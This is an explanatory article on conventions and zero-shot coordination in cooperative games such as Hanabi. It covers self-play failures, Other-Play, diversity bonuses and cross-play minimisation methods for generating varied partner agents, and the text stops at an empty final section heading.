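# Generating diverse conventions and adversarial teammates in cooperative games such as Hanabi

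## What is a convention, and why does self-play settle on one?

In a cooperative game, all players share one score. Many such games have several good ways to play, each of which works only if every player uses it. Each of these ways is a convention, like driving on the right. Programs that learn a game by playing with copies of themselves find conventions readily, but programs trained separately often find different ones and then fail as a team. Researchers have studied this failure closely in the card game Hanabi. They have also tried to produce many conventions so that they can train or test a program with partners that play in unfamiliar ways.

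The smallest case is a game for two people, A and B, who want to have dinner together and must each pick a restaurant without talking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), each of them gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not:

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1 | 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that one pair of learning programs practises this game and settles on Luigi's, while another pair, practising separately, settles on Fabio's. Each pair scores 1 every time, the maximum. If the pairs swap partners, one player in each new team goes to Luigi's and the other to Fabio's, so both teams score 0, even though no program has become worse at anything. If chance decides where each pair settles, two pairs agree half the time, so a mixed team's expected score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. With *k* equally good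 choices, the expected score is 1/*k*. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a version with robots that learn to swerve left or right to avoid each other. Robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

### Definitions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard definition in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes his account as arguably the received view in philosophy. For Lewis, a regularity in how a group behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity provided that nearly all the others conform. The members must also have roughly the same preferences, and all of this must be common knowledge. Finally, a convention is arbitrary, because there must be an incompatible regularity that everyone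 would want to follow if nearly everyone else did.

The alternative to a convention need not be equally good. Some philosophers go further and treat a convention's arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends, for instance, on how likely that solution was to emerge. This view fits Hanabi, where some conventions score a little higher than others and some emerge more often in training.

Machine learning papers use the word more loosely. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls any joint policy a convention. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has seen so far. The paper reserves "equilibrium convention" for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which neither player could score higher by changing alone. *NestRL* (2026) calls every equilibrium simply a "convention". *ConventionPlay* (2026) treats a convention as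 a set of policies, any two of which can cooperate, like speakers of one language. An adaptable policy can belong to several sets, like a bilingual speaker.

The loosest sense is too broad because it covers a team that plays to lose, and even the equilibrium sense covers some useless play. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) describes a "babbling equilibrium" in which no player tries to convey anything or looks for meaning in what the others do. Nobody gains by being the first to start communicating or the first to start interpreting. The most useful sense for Hanabi is therefore closer to Lewis's: a joint way of playing that works when all players follow it, though another would have worked as well.

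The general model for these games is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each player acts separately and sees only part of the situation. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, write it in one line:

(*n*, *S*, *A*, *P*, *r*, *O*, γ)

Here *n* players move through states in *S* by taking actions from *A*. *P* gives the probability of each next state, *r* gives the team's shared reward, and *O* determines what each player observes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each player's policy assigns a probability to every available action based on that player's own history of observations and actions.

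*J*(π¹, π²) is the expected total reward when the first player uses policy π¹ and the second uses π². Self-play is play or training in which an agent's partners are copies of itself, and the self-play score of a jointly trained pair π is *J*(π¹, π²). Cross-play is play between agents that were trained separately. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two pairs, π and ρ, as ½ [*J*(π¹, ρ²) + *J*(ρ¹, π²)], the average over both ways of mixing them. In the dinner game, each pair's self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score of the two pairs is 0. A best response to a partner is a policy that scores as high as possible with that partner. If self-play converges, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, which is true both when the two players go to Fabio's and when they go to Luigi's.

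Players who see only part of the game also need a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the hidden part. Cui and colleagues make explicit that a belief depends on both what the player has seen and which policy the player assumes the others used. In Hanabi, a player who assumes the wrong policy can ruin a game even when every inference they draw from that assumption is sound.

### Hanabi and its hints

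The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's cards but not their own.

On each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
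- **Discard.** The player throws a card away, draws a new one and recovers a token. The rules forbid this while the team has all eight.
- **Play.** If the card comes next on its colour's stack, it goes there. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives. Either way the player draws a new card.

That makes at most 20 possible moves: five discards, five plays, five colour hints and five rank hints. Finishing a stack also returns a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when every player has had one last turn after someone draws the last card. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, from 0 to 25, except that a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Bard et al. and Cui et al. both score the game this way.

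Bard and colleagues count at most 27 hints in a game of Hanabi: eight from the initial tokens, four from completed stacks and 15 from discards. Discards are limited to 15 because the team wants to play 25 of the 50 cards, and at least ten are still in hand when the deck runs out. A player needs both the colour and the rank to identify a card, and 27 hints cannot supply both for all 25 cards to be played. Good players therefore make each hint convey more than its literal content.

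Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much human players infer from hints beyond their literal content. For 9,017 plays in 425 human games, they computed the exact chance that each played card would fail, using only the literal hints and the cards in view. The actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than this calculation predicted. For agents trained by off-belief learning to read past actions literally, the difference was 1.6 points. The human players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may rely on them less. The difference is also an imperfect measure of convention use, because a partner who merely prefers to hint at playable cards would produce one too.

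One hint can have two meanings. In this example, the red stack is at 2, nobody has discarded a red card, and Anna holds none. Anna tells Ben that his second card, and no other, is red. There are eight red cards Ben can't see: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. If he takes the hint literally, his card has a 2 in 8 chance of being a 3, the only red card he could play.

Either of two conventions would work here. If a colour hint means "play this card", Ben can be sure that he holds a 3, so he plays it and the team gains a point. If it means "keep this card because it is the last copy of something we need", he can be sure that he holds the 5, the only red card that fits, and he keeps it until the stack reaches 4.

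Now suppose Anna follows one convention and Ben the other. If Anna means "play" and Ben reads "keep", he holds on to a playable 3 and the team has wasted a token. The opposite mistake is worse. If Anna hints at the red 5 to protect it and Ben plays it, the team loses a life and the only red 5, and the best score still possible drops from 25 to 24. Two more such mistakes would reduce the score to 0. Each time, Ben reasons correctly from a false assumption about how Anna chooses her hints.

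Learned agents show the same clash. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard, and another that used the different colours to indicate which card to play. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) separates "rule-dependent" behaviour, which carries over to a new partner, from "convention-dependent" behaviour, which does not. For example, a red 3 goes on a red 2 with every partner, but an agent has to learn again what a red hint means with each new one.

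### How chance becomes a signal

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and some of its actions will by chance correlate slightly with what it sees. Cui and colleagues explain how self-play affects such correlations, using the example of an action X that an agent happens to choose more often when its partner holds a playable card.

For example, suppose a particular card in the partner's hand is playable 40% of the time, and the agent takes action X in 30% of those cases but only 20% of the others. After X, the card is playable with probability (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.24, or 50%. After any other action, the probability is 0.28 / 0.76, or about 37%. The partner therefore does a little better by playing the card after X than after other actions, and training strengthens that response.

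This changes the value of taking X. In self-play, the learning target for an action adds up the agent's own reward, the partner's reward on the next turn and the estimated value of the rest of the game. Once the partner tends to play after X, taking X earns a point when the card is playable and loses a life when it is not, so training makes X more common in the first case and rarer in the second. If the frequencies reach 90% and 5%, the chance that the card is playable after X is 0.36 / 0.39, about 92%, so the partner has good reason to play it and X now means "play". The rules don't connect X with that card, and in another training run the initial accident could just as well have favoured action Y.

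A signal is hard to change once it has formed. A hint's meaning depends on all the situations in which the sender gives it, so switching to a better convention requires the sender to change at many decision points and the receiver to change at the same time. When Bard and colleagues ran the same learning method 50 times on two-player Hanabi, roughly a third of the runs were stuck below 15 points with no sign of further improvement.

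Repeating self-play with new random seeds can yield many conventions or just one, depending on the learning method. A second method in the same experiments, an agent called Rainbow, learned nearly the same strategy in every run. It hinted mostly at ranks, typically to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect that remembering only the last action left Rainbow few strategies to choose from, and that heavy early exploration gave all runs effectively the same starting point.

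### The 2019 results

*The Hanabi Challenge* reports that, after more than 20 billion steps of training, the best agent from a learning method called ACHA (Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent) averaged 22.73 points out of 25 in two-player self-play. Another learning method, the Bayesian Action Decoder, reached 23.92, and SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, scored 22.99.

Bard and colleagues then took the ten best ACHA agents from independent runs, added the best Rainbow agent, and played every combination for 1,000 games. The agents all scored 20 or more with copies of themselves, but their scores fell steeply when they played with each other, and some scored essentially zero in every mixed team. New pairs of ACHA agents averaged 2 or 3 points, according to *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the DeepMind / Google Brain post that announced the project. A simple hand-written strategy that gives hints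 at random averages 5.1. The scoring rule makes the drop larger, because a team that loses its third life forfeits the points for the cards it has placed. But the mixed teams lost all their lives almost at once, before they had built up good positions to lose.

### Other-Play

One cause of the failure is symmetry breaking, an arbitrary choice between options that differ only in their labels. Hanabi's five colours are such options. Swapping red and blue throughout the game changes nothing of substance, yet a self-play agent may use a red hint to mean "play your first card" and a blue hint to mean "discard it". An agent from another training run may learn the reverse.

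*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1. Two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, so their cross-play score is about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but self-play never settles on it because a pair trained together scores more with any of the other nine. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a similar game, with two symmetrical conventions that score the same and a safe fallback.

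Self-play maximises *J*(π¹, π²). Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues propose, instead maximises the average of *J*(π¹, φ(π²)) over relabellings φ drawn at random from Φ, the set of all relabellings that leave the game unchanged. The agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the copy's labels are shuffled. If the agent's policy is "always pull lever 3", the shuffled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine equal levers, so the policy earns 1/9 on average. The tenth lever has a different payoff, so no relabelling can move it, and a policy of always pulling it earns 0.9 every time.

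In Hanabi the relabellings are the 120 ways to permute five colours. In each training game, each player sees the cards and hints under its own random permutation, so when one player hints at the red cards, the other may see a hint at the blue ones. The players therefore cannot learn to rely on a code that gives each colour its own meaning. They can still use the literal content of a hint, because it picks out the cards of one colour and the partner sees which stack those cards belong to.

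Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD). They also tried a version of SAD with an auxiliary task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable or discardable. They trained 12 agents for every variant, using three random seeds for each of four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
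|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Compatibility barely lowered self-play scores, whereas the safe choice in the lever game gives up a tenth of the reward. Part of the gain came without relabelling from the auxiliary task, which pushes agents to act on what the hints literally establish.

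The improvement partly carried over to play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. In these averages, teams kept their points even if they lost all their lives. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so an agent's score with other runs of the same method is a weak predictor of how well it will play with humans.

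Relabelling does not remove every arbitrary choice. A rule that treats all colours alike is unaffected by it, and Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used any colour hint at all to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein and colleagues prove the general point with a two-round game in which each player chooses one of two levers, and they score 1 in each round if they match and −1 if they do not. The players can only guess in the first round, but if they match, they can coordinate in the second by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each plan is optimal under Other-Play and scores 0.5 on average, because the first round averages 0 and the players are sure of a point in the second round in the half of games where their first guesses matched. If one player repeats and the other switches, they score −1 in that second round instead, and the average falls to −0.5. Treutlein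 and colleagues suggest that a flaw of this kind, rather than poor optimisation, may explain the remaining gap of about eight points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play.

### Why compatible agents are not enough

Other-Play steers every training run towards the same kind of answer. In the lever game, it keeps only one of the ten conventions. Where it succeeds, its agents are good partners for each other, even across different implementations, as Wolski and colleagues found in the card game Yokai. For the same reason, it is a poor source of variety. It will not, for example, produce a partner that pulls lever 3 to test how another agent copes. Any variety that remains, such as repeating versus switching, is accidental and uncontrolled.

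Researchers want varied partners for both testing and training agents. For testing, Bard and colleagues proposed scoring an agent with a held-out pool of teammates that follow different strategies. Cui and colleagues warn that a pool that is too small or too uniform inaccurately measures how well the agent coordinates. For training, Sarkar and colleagues describe a cooking game in which an agent that has learned to expect its partner's onions from the right may not react properly when a person brings them from the left. To address this, they generate a diverse set of conventions and train a single agent on all of them.

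Both purposes belong mainly to ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with partners one has never met and could not plan with, who may play in any way, sensible or not. Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem in which two agents meet for the first time, but each was trained to cooperate with strangers, usually by the same agreed method. Treutlein and colleagues use the ten levers to show how much the two problems differ. Under zero-shot coordination, the right choice is the 0.9 lever, because the partner has reasoned the same way. With partners from ordinary self-play, that lever scores nothing, since none of them ever pulls it. At a first meeting, an agent can do no better than guess among the other nine, which matches one time in nine. If there is a second round, it can copy the lever its partner pulled. Practising that skill, or testing it fairly, requires partners who between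 them pull all nine.

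## Do agents that act differently follow different conventions?

One way to find partners who between them pull all nine levers is to collect agents that act differently from each other. This works in the lever game, where agents that pull different levers follow different conventions, but it often isn't enough in longer games. Two Hanabi agents can choose different moves in two out of every five situations and still score about as well together as with copies of themselves.

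### Hand-written agents, random seeds and checkpoints

The most direct approach is to write the partners by hand. A Hanabi competition that began in 2018 tested its entrants with a hand-written partner pool (a partner pool is the set of agents that another agent trains or is tested with). The pool was much like an earlier one in which most agents followed an ordered list of sensible rules, one moved at random, and one made risky plays and gave random hints. The winning entry averaged 13.28 points with the competition's pool and 20.57 with itself.

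A hand-written pool of agents contains only the differences its programmers thought of, and Cui and colleagues add that writing one takes expert knowledge and scales poorly. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* that designers can tune their agents to a public pool, but other researchers cannot repeat a test that uses a secret one.

Repeating self-play with new random seeds requires no knowledge of the game, but it doesn't guarantee variety, as the near-identical Rainbow agents showed. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows that variety can depend on a single training setting, the entropy bonus, which many learning methods use to reward an agent for keeping its choice of action random. The paper proves that with a large enough bonus, an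 idealised form of training reaches the same joint policy from every starting point. In Hanabi, a standard method with a fairly high bonus set a new record for cross-play between seeds, with scores close to self-play, so running it 50 times would produce agents with much the same convention.

Cui and colleagues worry, conversely, that if a change as small as the random seed leads to different conventions, agents will fail even with agents from other runs of the same method. That would make them poor test partners.

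Saved checkpoints add variety in skill. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play, which first trains 32 agents by self-play from different seeds in the cooking game Overcooked. The partner pool contains three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. A new agent then learns a best response to these 96 fixed partners.

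The new agent's team delivered 10.6 dishes per game when its partner was a program that imitated human players, but 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left the earlier checkpoints out of training. With untrained partners, the team delivered 8.6 dishes with the checkpoints and 1.0 without them. The checkpoints therefore helped a great deal, but the only variety they reliably add is in skill. An untrained agent has no convention, and a half-trained one may simply follow its eventual convention less skilfully.

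### A grid of behavioural traits

Canaan and colleagues looked for variety more systematically, using an algorithm called MAP-Elites. It divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells, or niches, and searches for the best agent in each one. Their 2019 grid had two traits:

- **Risk aversion** is the average probability that a card is playable when the agent plays it, judged only from the literal hints and the cards the agent can see.
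- **Communicativeness** is the share of turns on which the agent gives a hint when a hint token is available.

Both traits run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 400 niches. Each agent is a list of 15 rules from a set of 135, and it follows the first rule that applies. The search starts with 10,000 random lists and makes new ones by altering and combining the best lists found so far. Every candidate plays 100 games with a copy of itself. These games determine its niche and score, and the candidate replaces the niche's current agent if it scores higher.

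After a million candidates, 326 niches held an agent that scored above zero. Most of the empty niches combined very few hints with extreme attitudes to risk. For example, an agent that plays only cards it is sure of never plays anything if its partner never hints. The best agent averaged 20.51 points. It hinted on just under half of the turns when it could, and the cards it played had a more than 80% chance of being playable.

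Of the 326 agents, 22 scored above 19, the threshold Cui and colleagues set for a strong agent, although they write that this approach fails to produce any. However, those scores come from Canaan and colleagues, who let a team keep its points after losing all its lives, whereas Cui and colleagues give it 0. The average over the filled niches was also only 8.20, far below the 24 or so that learned agents reach. The grid offers many styles of play, but all 22 strong agents sit in one block of it, with risk aversion of at least 0.8 and communicativeness between 0.4 and 0.75.

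A second version, in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020), replaced risk aversion with information per play, which measures how much an agent knows about the cards it plays. A card scores 0 if the agent knows neither its colour nor its rank, 0.5 if it knows one, and 1 if it knows both. A partner could not work out an agent's risk aversion during a game, because it depends on the cards in the partner's own hand, which the partner cannot see. Information per play depends only on what both players know.

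Canaan and colleagues ran each version three times and paired agents that occupied the same niche in different runs:

| | 2019 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Niches filled, out of 400 | 324–326 | 310–311 |
| Best self-play score in each run | 20.16–20.68 | 19.99–20.43 |
| Average self-play score | 8.10 | 10.04 |
| Average score with the same niche from another run | 8.07 | 10.02 |
| Same action in the same situation | 58% | 62% |

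The paired agents chose different actions about 40% of the time, yet mixing them barely lowered scores. So in these pools, most differences in action were not differences in convention. The evidence is weaker for expert play, because weak agents dominate the averages and have few points to lose. All the agents also draw on the same human-written rules, which limits how much they can disagree about what a hint means.

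Agents from different niches scored lower together than with copies of themselves. In the first 2019 run, the average score was 6.64 over all pairs, compared with 8.20 in self-play. Some of that difference may come from mismatched styles and some from weak agents lowering the scores of strong ones.

The 2020 experiments also tested whether knowing a partner's niche helps. For each niche, Canaan and colleagues found the agent in the pool that scored best with that niche's occupant. A program given its partner's true niche used that agent's strategy and averaged 12.72 points. Always using the best all-round agent averaged 12.04, so choosing a strategy to suit each partner gained only about 0.7 points.

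When the program had to estimate the niche during play, its average fell to 10.35. In one case that Canaan and colleagues examined, its estimates of information per play were off by 0.27 on average, which is more than five niches. They suspect that the trait itself changes with the partner. An agent that plays any card likely enough to succeed will know more about its cards with one partner than with another, because partners give different hints. A niche measured in self-play therefore describes a pair of players as much as a single agent.

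### Measuring difference without traits

Someone has to choose the traits for MAP-Elites. Other methods avoid this by using statistical diversity, which measures how much policies differ in their actions or trajectories (full records of a game's states and actions), regardless of score. Training rewards each agent for scoring well in self-play and the population as a whole for being diverse.

One such method, ADAP, compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same state. Sarkar and colleagues implement it by adding this penalty to the training loss:

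*C* = average of exp(−*D*(π₁(*s*) ‖ π₂(*s*))) over states *s* and pairs of different policies

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If two policies choose every action with the same probabilities, *D* is 0 and the penalty is 1. If one goes left 90% of the time and the other 10%, *D* is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76, and the penalty drops to 0.17. Training lowers the penalty by making the policies act more differently.

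A single state is not enough in Hanabi, where the right action depends on everything a player has seen so far. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, therefore compare whole games. Their aim is an agent that copes with strangers. A self-play agent helps to decide which situations arise in its own games, so a new partner can easily lead it into one it has never met. To prevent this, they train a population of *n* policies together with one more policy, BR, which learns to be a best response to all of them. Training minimises

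*L* = −[ Σᵢ ( *J*(BR, πᵢ) + *J*(πᵢ, πᵢ) ) + *J*(BR, BR) + α JSD_γ(π₁, …, πₙ) ]

The first sum covers BR's score with each member of the population and each member's self-play score. The next term is BR's own self-play score, and the last is the diversity bonus, weighted by α.

The bonus generalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well the record of a game reveals which policy played it. It is 0 if all the policies behave identically, and it reaches its maximum, log *n*, if every record identifies its policy with certainty. Lupu and colleagues add a discount γ, separate from the one for rewards, that controls how much of the game counts at once. For policy *i*, trajectory τ and time step *t*, they define

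δᵢ,ₜ(τ) = ∏ₜ′ πᵢ(*a*ₜ′ | *s*ₜ′)^(γ^|*t* − *t*′|)

This multiplies the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the game, and actions further from step *t* count for less. With δ̄ₜ as the average of δᵢ,ₜ over the population and *T* as the number of steps, the bonus is

JSD_γ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ E[ (1/*T*) Σₜ log( δᵢ,ₜ(τ) / δ̄ₜ(τ) ) ]

where E is the average over games played by policy *i*. If γ = 1, every action counts fully at every step, and the formula gives the ordinary divergence between whole trajectories. If γ = 0, only the action at step *t* counts, so the formula compares the policies one move at a time.

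### The matrix game

Lupu and colleagues first tested this on a game in which each player moves once. Player 1 picks one of ten rows and player 2 picks one of ten columns. Row 1 or row 2 with column 1 gives a reward of 1. Each row from 3 to 10 gives 1 with the column of the same number and 0.02 with the columns next to that one, counting only columns 3 to 10. Every other combination gives 0.

The game has ten best outcomes, but column 1 is special because it works with two rows. The loss explains why training finds this column. The table below compares three possible populations of two policies, each population with its best response (BR). The table's third column is the sum of the five scores in the loss: the two policies' self-play scores, their two scores with the BR, and the BR's own self-play score.

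| Population | BR | Sum of scores | Diversity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play row 4, column 4 | Row 4, column 4 | 5 | 0 |
| One plays row 4, column 4; the other row 5, column 5 | Row 4, column 4 | 4.02 | α log 2 |
| One plays row 1, column 1; the other row 2, column 1 | Row 1, column 1 | 5 | α log 2 |

Only the last population gets both the full score and the full bonus. Without the bonus, the first population scores just as well, and nothing steers separate training runs towards the same row and column.

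Lupu and colleagues trained 50 populations of two agents with the diversity bonus, 50 without it, and 50 single agents. All learned to score 1 in self-play. The best responses to the diverse populations also scored 1 in cross-play, while the other two groups did only slightly better than chance. Training with a plain population was no better than ordinary self-play, which suggests that the two agents in each one had settled on the same solution.

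The two policies in the successful population, however, follow the same convention in every respect that affects the score. A partner who plays column 1 gets the same score whether the policy plays row 1 or row 2. The method succeeds here because it finds this irrelevant difference and then trains BR to rely on what the two policies share. This helps produce one widely compatible agent, but not a varied set of conventions.

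### The Hanabi results

In a longer paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) applied the method to Hanabi. All the agents trained with Other-Play, so none could rely on a code for particular colours. Lupu and colleagues' poster gives the scores:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Single Other-Play agent | 24.24 ± 0.02 | 23.65 ± 0.06 |
| Best response to a plain pool | 24.17 ± 0.04 | 23.66 ± 0.07 |
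| Best response to a pool with the diversity bonus | 24.22 ± 0.01 | 24.09 ± 0.02 |

As in the matrix game, a plain pool made no difference. The bonus raised cross-play by 0.43 points and reduced the gap between cross-play and self-play from about half a point to 0.13. The improvement is much larger than the stated errors, but these agents already cooperated well, as single agents from separate runs scored 23.65 together. The result is evidence that the bonus makes the best response more robust, but it doesn't show whether the pool contained any new conventions. Cui and colleagues complain that studies using such a bonus often don't report how much diversity it achieves.

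*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) measured how much agents' actions differed in two-player Hanabi, using a related diversity bonus. Without the bonus, the agents in the pool soon chose the same action in nearly every situation. With a bonus weight of 1, their actions stayed different. Raising the weight to 10 did not make them more diverse and lowered their self-play scores.

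*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) builds on Trajectory Diversity. It trains several populations, each with different extra rewards for intermediate steps, and their best responses then vote on each action.

### Differences that do not matter

Cui and colleagues illustrate the weakness of statistical diversity with a humanoid robot that can wiggle a finger at a different moment in each episode instead of learning new ways to walk. Suppose that 100 robots walk in the same way for 100 steps and each wiggles a finger at a different step. Each robot can be identified from its trajectory, so the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum of log 100, although there is only one gait. Longer games and more players make it easier to increase the divergence through such trivial differences, because the number of possible trajectories grows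 quickly with both.

In an Overcooked example from Sarkar and colleagues, two teams divide the cooking the same way, but their players take different routes around the kitchen. If the teams swap players, the mixed teams do just as well, because neither route gets in the partner's way. Statistical measures nevertheless treat the two teams as entirely different. Sarkar and colleagues also found that, in a small test game, ADAP typically produced several versions of one convention and missed the other.

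Lupu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They introduced the discount because many near-identical policies could otherwise earn the full bonus with a single trivial action in a long game. For example, two policies might behave identically in a 60-move game except at one move near the middle, where one chooses X 99% of the time and Y otherwise, and the other does the reverse. With γ = 1, the bonus is 0.64, close to the maximum of log 2, or 0.69. It falls to 0.06 with γ = 0.5 and to 0.01 with γ = 0.

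The discount therefore deals well with a single wiggle. But a robot that moves its fingers throughout the walk still gets a large bonus, and so do cooks whose routes differ at many steps. The discount also shrinks the bonus for differences that are brief but important. Two Hanabi agents might play alike until they receive a colour hint, which one reads as "play" and the other as "keep". That disagreement can ruin a game, but it may affect only one or two moves, so its bonus shrinks as it would for a single wiggle.

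Choosing traits protects better against trivial variation, because a Hanabi agent can reach a new niche only if it changes how often it hints or how much it knows about the cards it plays. However, the grid does not capture any difference its designers left out. Communicativeness measures how often an agent hints, but not which hints it gives or what they mean. Two agents with opposite codes can therefore fall into the same niche, and MAP-Elites keeps only the one with the higher score.

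Neither remedy checks whether a difference affects the partner. Sarkar and colleagues propose testing this by swapping players between teams. If the score stays the same, the difference probably does not matter for the task.

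## What happens when agents are rewarded for failing with each other?

Cross-play minimisation turns the test of swapping players between teams into a training method. It trains an agent to score high with copies of itself and low with other agents. A superficial difference, such as wiggling a finger or taking a new route around the kitchen, is not rewarded because it doesn't lower the score with other agents.

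Sarkar and colleagues derive the idea from a measure of how well a set of conventions *D* covers the partners that might turn up in a test. For each possible test partner ρ, they take the member of *D* that scores best with it, and then average over the test partners:

*N*(*D*) = average over ρ of max *J*(π, ρ), with π chosen from *D*

Adding a convention πₙ cannot lower this average, because there is now one more option for every partner. And if a test partner follows πₙ itself, the set now contains a match for it. So if *p*(πₙ) is the probability of meeting such a partner, *N*(*D*) rises by at least

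*p*(πₙ) × [ *J*_SP(πₙ) − max *J*_XP(πₙ, π) ]

where *J*_SP is the self-play score, *J*_XP is the cross-play score, and the maximum is over the old members of *D*. For example, suppose that test partners pull the nine one-point levers equally often and that *D* contains only an agent that pulls lever 3. Adding an agent that pulls lever 5 raises *N*(*D*) by 1/9 × (1 − 0), from 1/9 to 2/9. Adding a second agent that pulls lever 3 raises it by 1/9 × (1 − 1), or nothing.

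Nobody knows *p*(πₙ) in advance, so cross-play minimisation leaves it out and maximises the part in square brackets, usually with an adjustable weight on the second term.

### Learning incompatible policies

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, apply this to a whole population at once. Their method, LIPO, trains each joint policy π_A to maximise

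*J*_SP(π_A) − λ_XP max *J*_XP(π_A, π_B)

where π_B ranges over the rest of the population and λ_XP is the weight of the penalty. Only the most compatible other member counts. The levers show why this works better than an average. Suppose nine agents already pull the nine one-point levers, a tenth agent has yet to choose, and λ_XP is 0.5. Copying another agent's lever gives 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the unused lever gives 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so the tenth agent takes the unused one. If the penalty were the average over the nine others, copying would give 1 − 0.5 × 1/9, or about 0.94, and the population would never find the tenth convention.

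The method takes a lot of compute because every agent needs cross-play games with every other agent at each training step, which means 28 pairs for eight agents. Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025), in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, add that training all the agents together can be unstable. Sarkar and colleagues instead train agents one at a time and freeze each one after training, so each new agent has fixed policies to differ from.

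### Incompatible policies cannot be similar

Charakorn and colleagues support their objective with a theorem that incompatible policies are not similar. Under the definition that Loo and colleagues restate, two policies are compatible if they score at least as high in cross-play as in self-play. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) contains a short proof of a closely related result, which shows why the theorem holds.

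Call two teammates ε-similar if replacing one with the other multiplies the probability of every possible game by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A team's expected score is the sum, over all possible games, of each game's probability times its score. If no score is negative, every term in the sum changes by a factor within the same limits, and so does the total:

(1 − ε) *J*(π, ρ) ≤ *J*(π, ρ′) ≤ (1 + ε) *J*(π, ρ)

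Replacing a player with a similar one therefore changes the score little, so a large drop in score proves a large difference in behaviour. If a Hanabi team averages 24 points and a replacement player lowers the average to 12, ε must be at least 0.5, which means at least one possible game is at most half as likely as before.

Policies can differ without being incompatible. In the matrix game of Lupu and colleagues, the row 1 and row 2 policies never produce the same game, yet they are fully compatible.

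The theorem also doesn't establish whether either policy is a sensible way to play. An agent that deliberately loses with any unfamiliar partner is dissimilar to a cooperative agent in the sense the theorem requires.

### Variation within a convention

Because the main objective ignores compatible differences, Charakorn and colleagues add a second term to encourage some of them within each policy. Each player *i* receives its own random value *z*ᵢ, which influences how it acts. A separate network *q* learns to predict *z*ᵢ from the player's observation *o*ᵢ and its action probabilities, and the prediction loss is

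*L*_MI = −½ Σᵢ E[ log *q*(*z*ᵢ | *o*ᵢ, πᵢ(· | *o*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ)) ]

Training subtracts λ_MI *L*_MI from the objective, so a player is rewarded for behaviour that reveals its value of *z*. With two equally likely values, the loss is log 2, about 0.69, when both lead to the same behaviour, and 0 when the network can always tell them apart. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between *z* and behaviour, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other.

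This is statistical diversity again, but the self-play term keeps it within one convention. The players draw their values independently, so neither can rely on knowing the other's, and variation that a partner can't handle lowers the team's score.

### What LIPO found

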